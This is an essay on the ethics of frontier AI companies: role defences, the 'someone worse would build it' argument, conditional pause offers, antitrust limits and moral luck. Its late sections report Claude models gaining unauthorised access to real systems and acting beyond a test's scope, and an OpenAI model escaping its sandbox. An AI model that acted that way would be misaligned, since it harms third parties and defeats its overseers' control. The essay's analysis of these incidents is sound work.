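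Applbaum writes the best case for Sanson as a debate with the writer Mercier, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26* summarises. Sanson argues that courts decide who dies and that he only carries out the sentence. If he let his own opinions interfere, prisoners' lives would depend on his whims instead of the law. He would even execute an innocent person condemned by a proper court, because citizens who stop trusting the state to punish will do it themselves. He also distinguishes executing Robespierre, which only he could do, from killing him, which any number of vengeful people would have done.

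Mercier replies that the law may require executions, but it does not require anyone to become an executioner. If a good executioner has to be a bad man, it is wrong to be a good executioner.

Sanson concedes that some professions are bad and that he has to judge whether his own is worthy. But he refuses to reopen the question for each prisoner, because if he killed only the people he personally condemned, he would be an assassin. He also says he would quit if the state became so unstable that his work no longer kept order. So even the best version of the role defence accepts something very like premise 2. Birch's testers, like Hazel's, can leave it to others to ask whether their company's work is worthy, but somebody at Birch has to ask.

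Birch also has a weaker claim to its role than Sanson had. A king appointed Sanson and courts chose his prisoners, but no such authority ever decided that the world needed Birch. Where a government must approve AI models before release, a developer's position is slightly closer to Sanson's, but the government approves only the product and doesn't decide whether its maker should exist.

Applbaum doubts that roles can justify much. He accepts that there can be roles a person performs well only by being bad, which supports judging people relative to their roles, since someone can truly be a "good executioner". But he argues that roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. He imagines a country called Roland, where people lie, pollute and avoid debts only as faithful trustees for one another. The people of Roland are proud of their virtue, but their victims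 suffer exactly what they would in the selfish country next door.

Applbaum rejects redescription as a defence. For example, a business may say that it merely failed to perform a contract, when it also broke a promise. Similarly, Birch can truthfully say that it released a model in line with its framework, but the same release also sped up the race.

Applbaum is also sceptical of the claim that people can safely pursue narrow aims because the whole system takes everything into account. He thinks anyone who makes this claim has to show how the system does so. That is difficult for frontier AI. When CBS News profiled Anthropic in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Congress had not passed any law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, and Dario Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions.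 Even a system that works well does not automatically excuse the people in it. Applbaum points out that conflicting opinions may be good for public debate, but this gives nobody a reason to believe something false. He is equally sceptical of the excuse that someone else would do the same thing or worse, which AI companies also use.

Dividing a company's work into roles can also keep everyone from asking whether the company should exist. *The Compartmentalization of Life into Social Roles* describes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's worry that people who follow the norms of each separate role disregard a greater good. At Birch, the testers may be responsible for tests and the sales staff for revenue, while nobody is responsible for asking that question.

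Individual employees may ask the question anyway. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and urged other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He thought both Anthropic and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly. Mercier would have approved, but if the people most troubled by the question leave, those who remain are less likely to ask it.

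### Cigarettes, warheads and AI models

The argument from caring about harm does not apply equally well to a cigarette maker, a weapons laboratory and an AI company, even if all three are careful. Suppose the cigarette maker buys clean tobacco, prints honest warnings, refuses to sell to teenagers and has not had a factory accident in thirty years. The laboratory designs nuclear warheads that cannot go off by accident, guards its plans closely and reports every mishap. The AI company tests its models as thoroughly as Birch does.

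| | Cigarette maker | Weapons laboratory | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is harm the normal result of the product? | Yes, when customers use it as intended | Only if someone uses the weapon, though the threat of harm is its purpose | No, most uses are harmless |
| Do informed people dispute that the business does more harm than good? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Can the company see the harm? | Yes | Yes, it calculates the damage | It can see the danger, but not how the harms and benefits will balance |

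The cigarette maker has the weakest case. It doesn't want anyone to get cancer, but Foot gives the example of merchants who knowingly sell poisoned oil for profit without wanting to hurt anyone, and she thought they still set the harm in motion. Using clean tobacco removes only a small part of the danger, because most of it comes from smoking itself. If the company seriously asked whether it should exist, it could easily see that the answer is no. Some investors refuse to hold tobacco shares however well a company behaves.

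A tobacco company's best defence is that adults choose to smoke, although addiction makes this less convincing. An AI company cannot use this defence for a catastrophe that would kill people who never used its products. Applbaum warns against confusing what people expect with what they consent to, and someone can expect an AI race without agreeing to it.

People at the weapons laboratory could seriously ask whether their work does harm and decide to stay. Some informed people think nuclear weapons prevent wars, others think they will eventually cause a far worse one, and both groups include people who care a great deal about harm. The laboratory also fits the role defence better than the other two, since a government commissions the warheads and decides whether to use them. Its carefulness could be a virtue if the people who run it have thought hard about what the weapons are for and would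 stop if they changed their minds.

With AI, the useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangers in Anthropic's models, told CBS News that the capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon are usually the ones that could help make vaccines. CBS also reported that around 300,000 businesses were using Anthropic's model, Claude, many for things like customer service. So an AI company, unlike the cigarette maker, can't infer from the ordinary use of its product that it should close.

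People also disagree about how much harm AI companies will do, and what kind. In a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, the British politician Darren Jones wrote that the debate ran from the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" before a share sale. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary errors and misuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* mentions people using Claude for fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Her criticism could apply to any developer whose safety framework covers only catastrophes.

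A dispute about whether a company's business does harm is a good excuse only if the company didn't dishonestly help create the dispute. Cigarette companies spent decades encouraging doubt about whether smoking caused cancer, so they could hardly use that doubt as an excuse. An AI company that funded only research whose results it expected to like would have the same problem.

Anthropic, at least, has considered the danger. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described the arrival of very powerful AI as possibly the most serious national security threat in a century, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He told CBS News that AI is an experiment and that Anthropic is "trying to put bumpers or guardrails on that experiment". Adding guardrails is an incomplete reason for Anthropic to exist, because Anthropic is also one of the companies running the experiment. To know whether it should exist, a company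 would have to compare the good its guardrails do with the harm it does by speeding the experiment up.

### What Birch could have known

The argument concerns harm that a company could have expected. Suppose that before Birch opened, the evidence available to its founders gave a 60% chance that it would start a race and raise the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, and a 40% chance that its research would lower the risk by two points. The expected change was an increase of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 points. If nothing else mattered, the founders should have stayed out. The argument counts against Birch's character even if, by luck, no race began.

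Suppose the evidence gave only a 10% chance of a race and a 90% chance that the research would help. The expected change was 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3 points, so opening was reasonable. If the race happened anyway, the argument gives no reason to think less of the founders. But once Birch can see the race, it has to reconsider whether to operate, and the answer may differ from what it would have been at the start, because closing might not end a race that others have joined. In the family that served rotten meat, the argument applies to Carol, who knew, and to Bob, who could have known, but not to Don.

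Premise 3 is true only if "could have known" means that Birch would have found out by asking in earnest. It isn't enough that evidence existed somewhere, because even conscientious people miss things. This makes premise 4 hard to establish for a real company. Carlsmith and Samin have both thought seriously about whether Anthropic does more harm than good, and they disagree. A critic who says that Anthropic could have known it should not exist has to show that a fair inquiry would have reached Samin's answer.

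The argument depends mainly on premise 2, the only premise that connects careful testing to the decision to participate. Premise 1 follows from what safety character means, premise 3 follows from a suitable definition of "could have known", and premise 4 is about one company. Premise 2 is hard to reject when a company has been warned that its work could kill a great many people. Some critics of AI companies may not welcome its implication that a company that never asked whether it should exist has the same defect of character whether the answer would have been yes or no.

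## Is the decision to build advanced AI part of a company's conduct?

A conduct rating usually covers only what a company does once it exists, so it leaves out the biggest thing Birch's founders ever did about AI risk, which was to start a second company building frontier AI. People leave out the founding for convenience, which is not an error, but founders can start a company carefully or carelessly, like anything else they do.

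The decision to start Birch was its founders' alone, because Birch did not exist when they made it. But Birch's board decides to keep the company going whenever it approves a budget, so if companies can act at all, that decision is one of Birch's acts.

Founders can fairly be judged only on what they could have known at the time. In 2015, OpenAI's founders could know that Google had bought DeepMind the year before, but they could hardly have foreseen that a chatbot would set off a commercial race seven years later. Anyone who founded a frontier AI company in 2023 could have known about the race, because it was widely reported by then.

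In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls facing the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" years before Anthropic existed. He concluded that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so how they build it matters as well as whether they do. That seems right, but to settle whether Anthropic in particular should build it, he also needs a claim about what would happen if Anthropic stayed out.

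### "If we do not, someone worse will"

Founders of AI companies have argued from the beginning that advanced AI will be built with or without them, so it is better that they help build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk, in an email later made public in a lawsuit, that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They helped found OpenAI that year, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause the development of the most advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so xAI would try to build it well.

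In 2023 OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence at all. It expected the technology to lead to a much better world, and it thought that trying to stop it would be risky and very difficult. The second reason implies that somebody will build superintelligence, but not that they will be worse than OpenAI. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further, writing that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he added that a company run the way he describes could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without that company.

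A company that builds AI for profit or national prestige, and says so, has not claimed anything about who would build AI in its place. Wherever it is based, it cannot use this defence unless someone else makes that claim for it.

The history is a problem for the defence. Altman was worried about an existing company and responded by helping to start another, and Musk later did much the same. Each may have been right about the competitor he had in mind. But every new entrant can give the same reason, and each entry makes that reason more persuasive to the next, so the field can fill with companies that would all prefer fewer competitors.

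### What the defence needs

Some invented numbers show how much the defence has to establish. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% while Birch operates. If Birch closes and careless Dogwood picks up its customers, staff and investors, the risk is 23%. If Birch closes and nobody picks them up, the whole field slows down and the risk is 15%. Let *p* be the chance that Dogwood takes Birch's place. The expected risk after Birch closes is then

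23*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 + 8*p*

This is above 20 only if *p* is more than 62.5%. If Birch's directors put the chance that someone worse would step in at 55%, closing would bring the expected risk down to 19.4%. In this example, a worse replacement being probable is not enough to make closing increase the risk, even though the directors sincerely believe one is probable and may well be right. Delay matters too, because a replacement who arrives three years later gives everyone else three years to prepare.

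So the defence works only if its claim about who would replace the company is true and the company behaves better than that replacement. If Birch were as careless as Dogwood, the risk with Birch in business would already be 23%, and closing could never raise it, since 15 + 8*p* is at most 23. Birch is therefore justified in taking part only if it behaves well. If a critic shows that Birch has stopped testing its models properly, Birch may have lost its only reason to be in business.

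The comparison is between a company and whatever would replace it, which may not be the company ranked just below it in a published rating. If Anthropic closed, many of its safety researchers might go to OpenAI or Google DeepMind and make those companies more careful. Birch also has to be better than Dogwood by enough to make up for the chance that nobody would have replaced Birch.

The defence also requires the company to be ready to stop if either of these claims turns out to be false. If Birch would carry on whatever it learned about Dogwood, then Dogwood is not why it carries on. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise of the right kind. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes in his November essay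 that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But the replacement defence could fail while safe AI remained possible, for example because Anthropic's rivals had become just as careful, and his promise does not commit Anthropic to stopping in that case.

### George's job

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George is a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he is opposed to such weapons. The colleague replies that refusing won't make the laboratory go away, and the post will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will push the research harder.

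Williams doubted that George should take the job, though a utilitarian would think it obvious that he should. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as distinct from what other people will do if we refuse. In his view, if George has to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best outcome, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and he has lost his integrity.

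How well this argument fits AI companies depends on who is in George's position. Amodei isn't opposed to AI and has hoped since 2014 that it would cure diseases, so building it doesn't betray any commitment of his. The argument has more force against someone who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet and builds it anyway.

George also does good by working slowly, which is why the older chemist wants him in the job. An AI company that works slowly loses its customers and its influence, so it has to keep up with its more zealous competitors to have any effect on them. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices, but he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race. If George had taken the job to slow the research down and then become the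 laboratory's most productive chemist, the older chemist's argument would no longer apply.

### Beans and bombers

In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the claim that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it." He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. On one raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the next, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a person's share in a harm counts even when it is too small to notice.

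This rules out the excuse that one company's contribution is too small to matter. Suppose ten companies each bring dangerous AI forward by two weeks. Each could call two weeks trivial, but together they have removed twenty weeks in which people could have learned to control it. A different excuse, the replacement defence, is that another bandit would have taken the same beans if this one had stayed at home. Glover thought that if this is true, the consequences give the bandit little reason to refuse beyond side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse.

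Those side effects might be large for AI companies, since there are so few of them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, made this the main question in an interview. If a company had a model that might be able to take over the world and might want to, he would ask what a pause would achieve. People might conclude that the danger was real and pass laws, or they might laugh at the doomsayers and carry on. He did not think he could say in advance which test result should make a company stop. That is honest, but it means outsiders have almost no way to check whether a company is ready to stop.

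Glover also discussed people who refuse to take part in an evil even if their refusal changes nothing. He named this attitude after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who urged people not to take part in lies even if lies ruled the world. Glover was wary of making this an absolute rule, because someone may then let other people suffer to avoid doing wrong themselves.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for taking part in a collective act even when their own contribution makes no difference. His central case is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew noticeably affected the firestorm. Kutz still holds the crews accountable because each intentionally did its part in the joint attack.

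Kutz's principle applies most directly inside a company. An engineer who trains Dogwood's models is still responsible for that work even if a colleague would have done it instead. The principle fits the race between companies less well because, unlike the crews that bombed Dresden, Birch and Dogwood are rivals with no common plan. Kutz found it harder to explain accountability for harms like air pollution, which people cause without trying to act together.

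Even so, Kutz shows that this defence doesn't let Birch deny taking part. If one of Birch's models causes a disaster, the disaster is still Birch's, even if Dogwood's model would have caused the same one. At best, Birch can say that it had good enough reasons to take part in something terrible.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith comes closer to George than Amodei does. In November 2025 he published a post about leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he was to help design the character of its AI model Claude. He puts the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's whole future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it. He also believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence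 safely. He spent most of a year working out the most promising plan he could, and describes it as either getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem for us.

He nevertheless judges Anthropic to be net positive in expectation. A frontier company can do some useful things better than others can, such as studying the alignment of the most advanced models, publishing evidence of frightening behaviour and setting an example for the industry. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its part in speeding up the race. But he distrusts any story in which Anthropic does them even when they would cripple its business. He also says that any comparison with a world without Anthropic has to consider what its staff would be doing instead, and that the company may be concentrating too much of the field's talent in one place.

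Carlsmith does not treat Anthropic's net impact as decisive for whether he should work there. He says that, as a first approximation, someone who joins an organisation helps it do more of what it is already doing, which is a strong reason to avoid a harmful one. But a particular person's work can have the opposite effect. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there. He accepts that a job could do good on balance and still be wrong to take, and on that question he relies mostly on his intuition about people he knows.

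He is stricter about the companies themselves. He does not think that cures and economic growth currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may build it anyway, and he notes that people can abuse this one too, for instance if they mostly want to be involved. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try. It doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down alone in the actual world. But a time may come when it should, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

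If Carlsmith is right, the replacement defence alone has to justify the decision to take part. Amodei thinks there are other justifications. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because AI's benefits are so great, and believes that with the right choices people can make the risks very small.

Critics have replied to both men. Mikhail Samin disputes the estimate. A commenter on Carlsmith's post asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic when honestly concluding that training should stop could cost him a great deal of money. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and planned to take the shares for now and keep thinking about it. Another commenter wrote that many of Anthropic's staff seem to share Carlsmith's view of the danger, but that the company's lobbying does not reflect it.

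Amodei says that Anthropic induces a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but argues that Anthropic also induces rivals to race to superintelligence. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, he argues, the first race does not justify the second. He adds that Amodei himself says a company can lead by example from second place.

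### Offers to stop if others stop

Since June 2026 several companies have offered to slow down together. The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects on society, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design their own successors. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who was in front. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a joint pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped, and somebody would have to decide when it began and ended.

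This expectation is weaker than a promise, and some readers did not believe it. Outlook Business quoted Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, who thought Anthropic wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take" before its share sale. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic was asking the government to save people from Anthropic.

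Many employees seem to want the offer to be real. In July, staff at several leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

On 30 November, OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The proposal calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but asks for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and argues that without shared rules the cautious companies would fall behind. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be,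 who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them:

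- Loss misses whatever a model learns in the later stage of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
- Companies would put more effort into the later stage, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

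Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The objections are sensible, and a company that wanted no limits would have had little reason to publish its loss figures. But by early December the two companies were still discussing what to measure, and neither had named a level at which it would stop.

### What antitrust law forbids

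The companies also have a legal problem, because a joint pause might look like an agreement between competitors to limit output. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and US courts ordinarily condemn competitors' agreements to limit output without considering any justification. Felstead doubts that an appeal to safety would help much, because the Supreme Court has already rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. He points out that commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause credible but would also be evidence of an illegal agreement.

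Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California in September 2026. They claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown, largely on 12 September (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

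The suit gives the companies a better excuse for not agreeing to slow down together, but it doesn't excuse them for failing to stop on their own. The plaintiffs do not object to a company that slows down unilaterally. Felstead makes the same distinction, since antitrust liability of this kind requires an agreement. He adds that a law obliging every developer to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the problem. It is therefore fair to ask a company that cites antitrust law how hard it is working for such a law. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

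### When the offer excuses going on

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better for itself by going on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. If that describes what a company wants, its offer to stop is worth nothing without enforcement. A company that mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe is in a different game. Take Birch and Dogwood again, with the risk of catastrophe in each case:

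| | Dogwood stops | Dogwood goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Birch stops | 5% | 22% |
| Birch goes on | 12% | 20% |

If Birch cares only about the risk, it should stop if and only if Dogwood does. "We will stop if others do" is then the right policy, and Birch is excused for continuing while Dogwood continues. But the 22% figure assumes a 7/8 chance that Dogwood would take Birch's place. If the chance were only 1/4, the formula 15 + 8*p* would give 17%, and Birch's offer would put a condition on stopping when it should stop whatever Dogwood did.

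So the offer excuses a company only if the replacement defence already works. It gives some evidence that the company would stop if it could do so safely, but it doesn't show who would take the company's place. Carlsmith considers whether Anthropic should instead act on the policy it would want every developer to follow, which might mean stopping first. He rejects this because some developers seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does.

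Companies in quite different positions can make the same offer, so outsiders have to look at what each does without waiting for the others. OpenAI has stopped some work unilaterally. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September it paused again after another escape, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without collapsing. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up building advanced AI, since a company can pause to deal with a safety problem and still intend to continue.

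Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, whether or not its rivals do the same. In November it added a trial rule that it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's earlier plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

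In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) views the waiting period more favorably. His group at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A separate six-week delay to one training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

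Birch could continue at less than full speed, an option that Lifland's fallback includes and the conditional offer leaves out. If Birch's reason for continuing is that Dogwood would otherwise take over, it only needs to stay close enough to Dogwood to prevent that, and any extra speed needs a separate justification. Amodei offers one when he argues that the leading company has the most influence over the rest. For this to justify the extra speed, the influence must be enough to make up for the time that everyone loses when the leader speeds up.

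## How much should luck count in judging an AI company?

Whether Birch helps by staying in the race depends partly on things it cannot control, such as whether its rivals copy its tests. It seems unfair to praise or blame anyone for such things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the Control Principle: we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things they control. If two drivers obey every rule of the road and one of them kills a dog that runs in front of the car, we don't think worse of that driver.

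In practice, people often break the principle. They blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose shot missed because the victim tripped. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in two articles in the 1970s. Williams called it "moral luck" and expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction. Nagel suspected that the problem has no solution. If we set aside everything a person doesn't control, including their upbringing and temperament, there may be nothing left to judge.

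According to the encyclopedia, the Control Principle may apply to some kinds of moral judgement and not to others. Luck should count in judging net impact, because that judgement is about what happens in the world. If a model kills a thousand people, those deaths count however careful its developer was. Safety character is a tendency, and later events can't change what a company's tendency was when it made a decision. It is harder to say how much luck should affect blame for what a company did.

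### Two careless companies

Suppose two AI companies, Cedar and Dogwood, each launch a model without checking whether it would help someone attack a water supply. A criminal uses Dogwood's model to poison a town's water, but nobody tries this with Cedar's. Nagel called this difference luck in results.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman would say that Dogwood is responsible for more than Cedar, because it is responsible for the poisoning, but that the two are equally blameworthy. That seems right. Only Dogwood owes the town compensation, but a critic who calls it careless should say the same of Cedar. The law is less consistent. American courts usually punish murder more than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, sets the same penalty for some attempts as for the completed crimes.

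Results also deserve attention because they are evidence of how careful a company is. Suppose half of all AI companies are careless, and that in any year 10% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones have a serious accident. If all we know about a company is that it had an accident this year, the chance that it is careless rises from 50% to 10/(10 + 2), or 83%. If all we know is that it had no accident, the chance barely falls, to 90/(90 + 98), or 48%. An accident is therefore much stronger evidence than a year without one. Once investigators know exactly which tests a company ran and why, the accident adds much less evidence.

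Williams thought that only success can justify some choices. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for Tahiti without knowing whether he will ever paint anything great. If the painter fails because he lacks talent, his project was a mistake, but if he injures his hand on the voyage, he never finds out whether it was. The founders of an AI company who hope to prove that frontier AI can be made safe are in a similar position. If their methods don't work on powerful models, they were wrong about the central premise of their project. But Williams accepted that the painter's family might still have a complaint against him if he succeeded, and an AI company's founders put far more people at risk than their own families.

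### The judge nobody bribed

In an example of luck in circumstances from Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck*, two corrupt judges would each take a bribe, but by chance only one of them gets a case in which somebody offers one. The other has a clean record and the same character.

An AI company can also have a clean record through luck. Several leading companies have loosened their safety pledges under competitive pressure. A developer whose models have never come near a danger threshold has not had to choose between a pledge and a launch, so it deserves no credit for not breaking its pledge. Money also matters, because Google can pay for a long delay out of its advertising business, while a start-up might run out of cash. If both delay a model for three months, the start-up has given better evidence of its character.

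Reviewers can partly correct for this by looking for decisions in which caution hurt the company. In October 2026 Dario Amodei answered a critic by listing such decisions by Anthropic, including supporting a California safety law, filtering biology questions very aggressively and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions hurt Anthropic substantially, but thinks that other considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced several of them. If he is right, those decisions show less about Anthropic's character than the harm to the company suggests.

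Nagel also thought that people are lucky or unlucky in their characters. Such luck excuses companies less than people, because founders choose their investors, write the company's charter and decide who can dismiss the chief executive, while nobody chooses their parents. A company that promised its investors very fast growth can't later call their impatience bad luck.

### Ten miners

Floodwater is about to reach ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. A rescuer thinks each is equally likely and has enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, but blocking the wrong one sends all the water to the miners and kills all ten. If the rescuer blocks neither, the water divides and only one miner dies. Donald Regan published a case of this kind in 1980, and Derek Parfit later made it well known.

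| | Saved if they are in A | Saved if they are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuer should block neither shaft, even while knowing that this is not the best act, since blocking one of the shafts would save all ten. The best act here differs from the one that is reasonable on the evidence, and a conscientious person has to aim at the reasonable one. This case depends only on what the rescuer knows, unlike Parfit's cases of blameless wrongdoing, which depend on good motives.

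If the rescuer blocks A anyway and the miners turn out to be there, everyone survives, but the rescuer was still reckless. Now suppose a reliable witness had made it 95% likely that the miners were in A. Blocking A would then save 9.5 miners in expectation, which is better than nine, so it would be the right choice. If the miners were in B after all, all ten would die through bad luck, even though the rescuer had chosen reasonably.

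A rescuer should be judged on the evidence they could easily have got as well as the evidence they had. If a logbook by the door recorded which shaft the miners had entered, reading it would raise the expected number of survivors from nine to ten. A rescuer who never opened it would be negligent, even though blocking neither shaft was the best choice given what they knew.

An AI company often has an option like blocking neither shaft. It can release a new model to a few hundred customers and watch what happens. This delays the benefits for everyone else but avoids the worst outcomes. If the company instead releases the model to everybody with little evidence that it is safe, and nothing goes wrong, it resembles the rescuer who guessed correctly.

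### What Anthropic could have checked

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

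Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents about earlier models. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which could make them look like misfortune, but later walked the letter back.

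Anthropic therefore knew that its models might do harm to finish a task, and it had switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests, so it had strong reason to make sure the models could not reach the internet. Failing to check looks like negligence. If someone at the company had suspected that the connection was live and gone ahead anyway, that would have been recklessness.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own trials, as was its standard practice at the time, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The institute reported that no harm resulted, which was lucky for the people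 affected, but neither Anthropic nor the institute can take credit for that.

Anthropic's later actions are better evidence about its conduct. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some of the tests that had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further case as serious. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic also raised its estimate of one category of risk from its models from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents. Raising the estimate was sensible because the incidents were evidence about the models, whether or not anyone got hurt.

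### The surgeon whose patient died

People find it hard to use results only as evidence. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates judged other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man has heart trouble. An operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On average, the operation adds 3.8 years of life (0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 10), and the doctor goes ahead. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the patient died.

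The students understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had, so the outcome was not evidence of hidden carelessness. They still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. In the gambles, they also rated the thinking as better when the option the gambler had turned down would have gone badly. Students who were asked about this said they should not consider outcomes.

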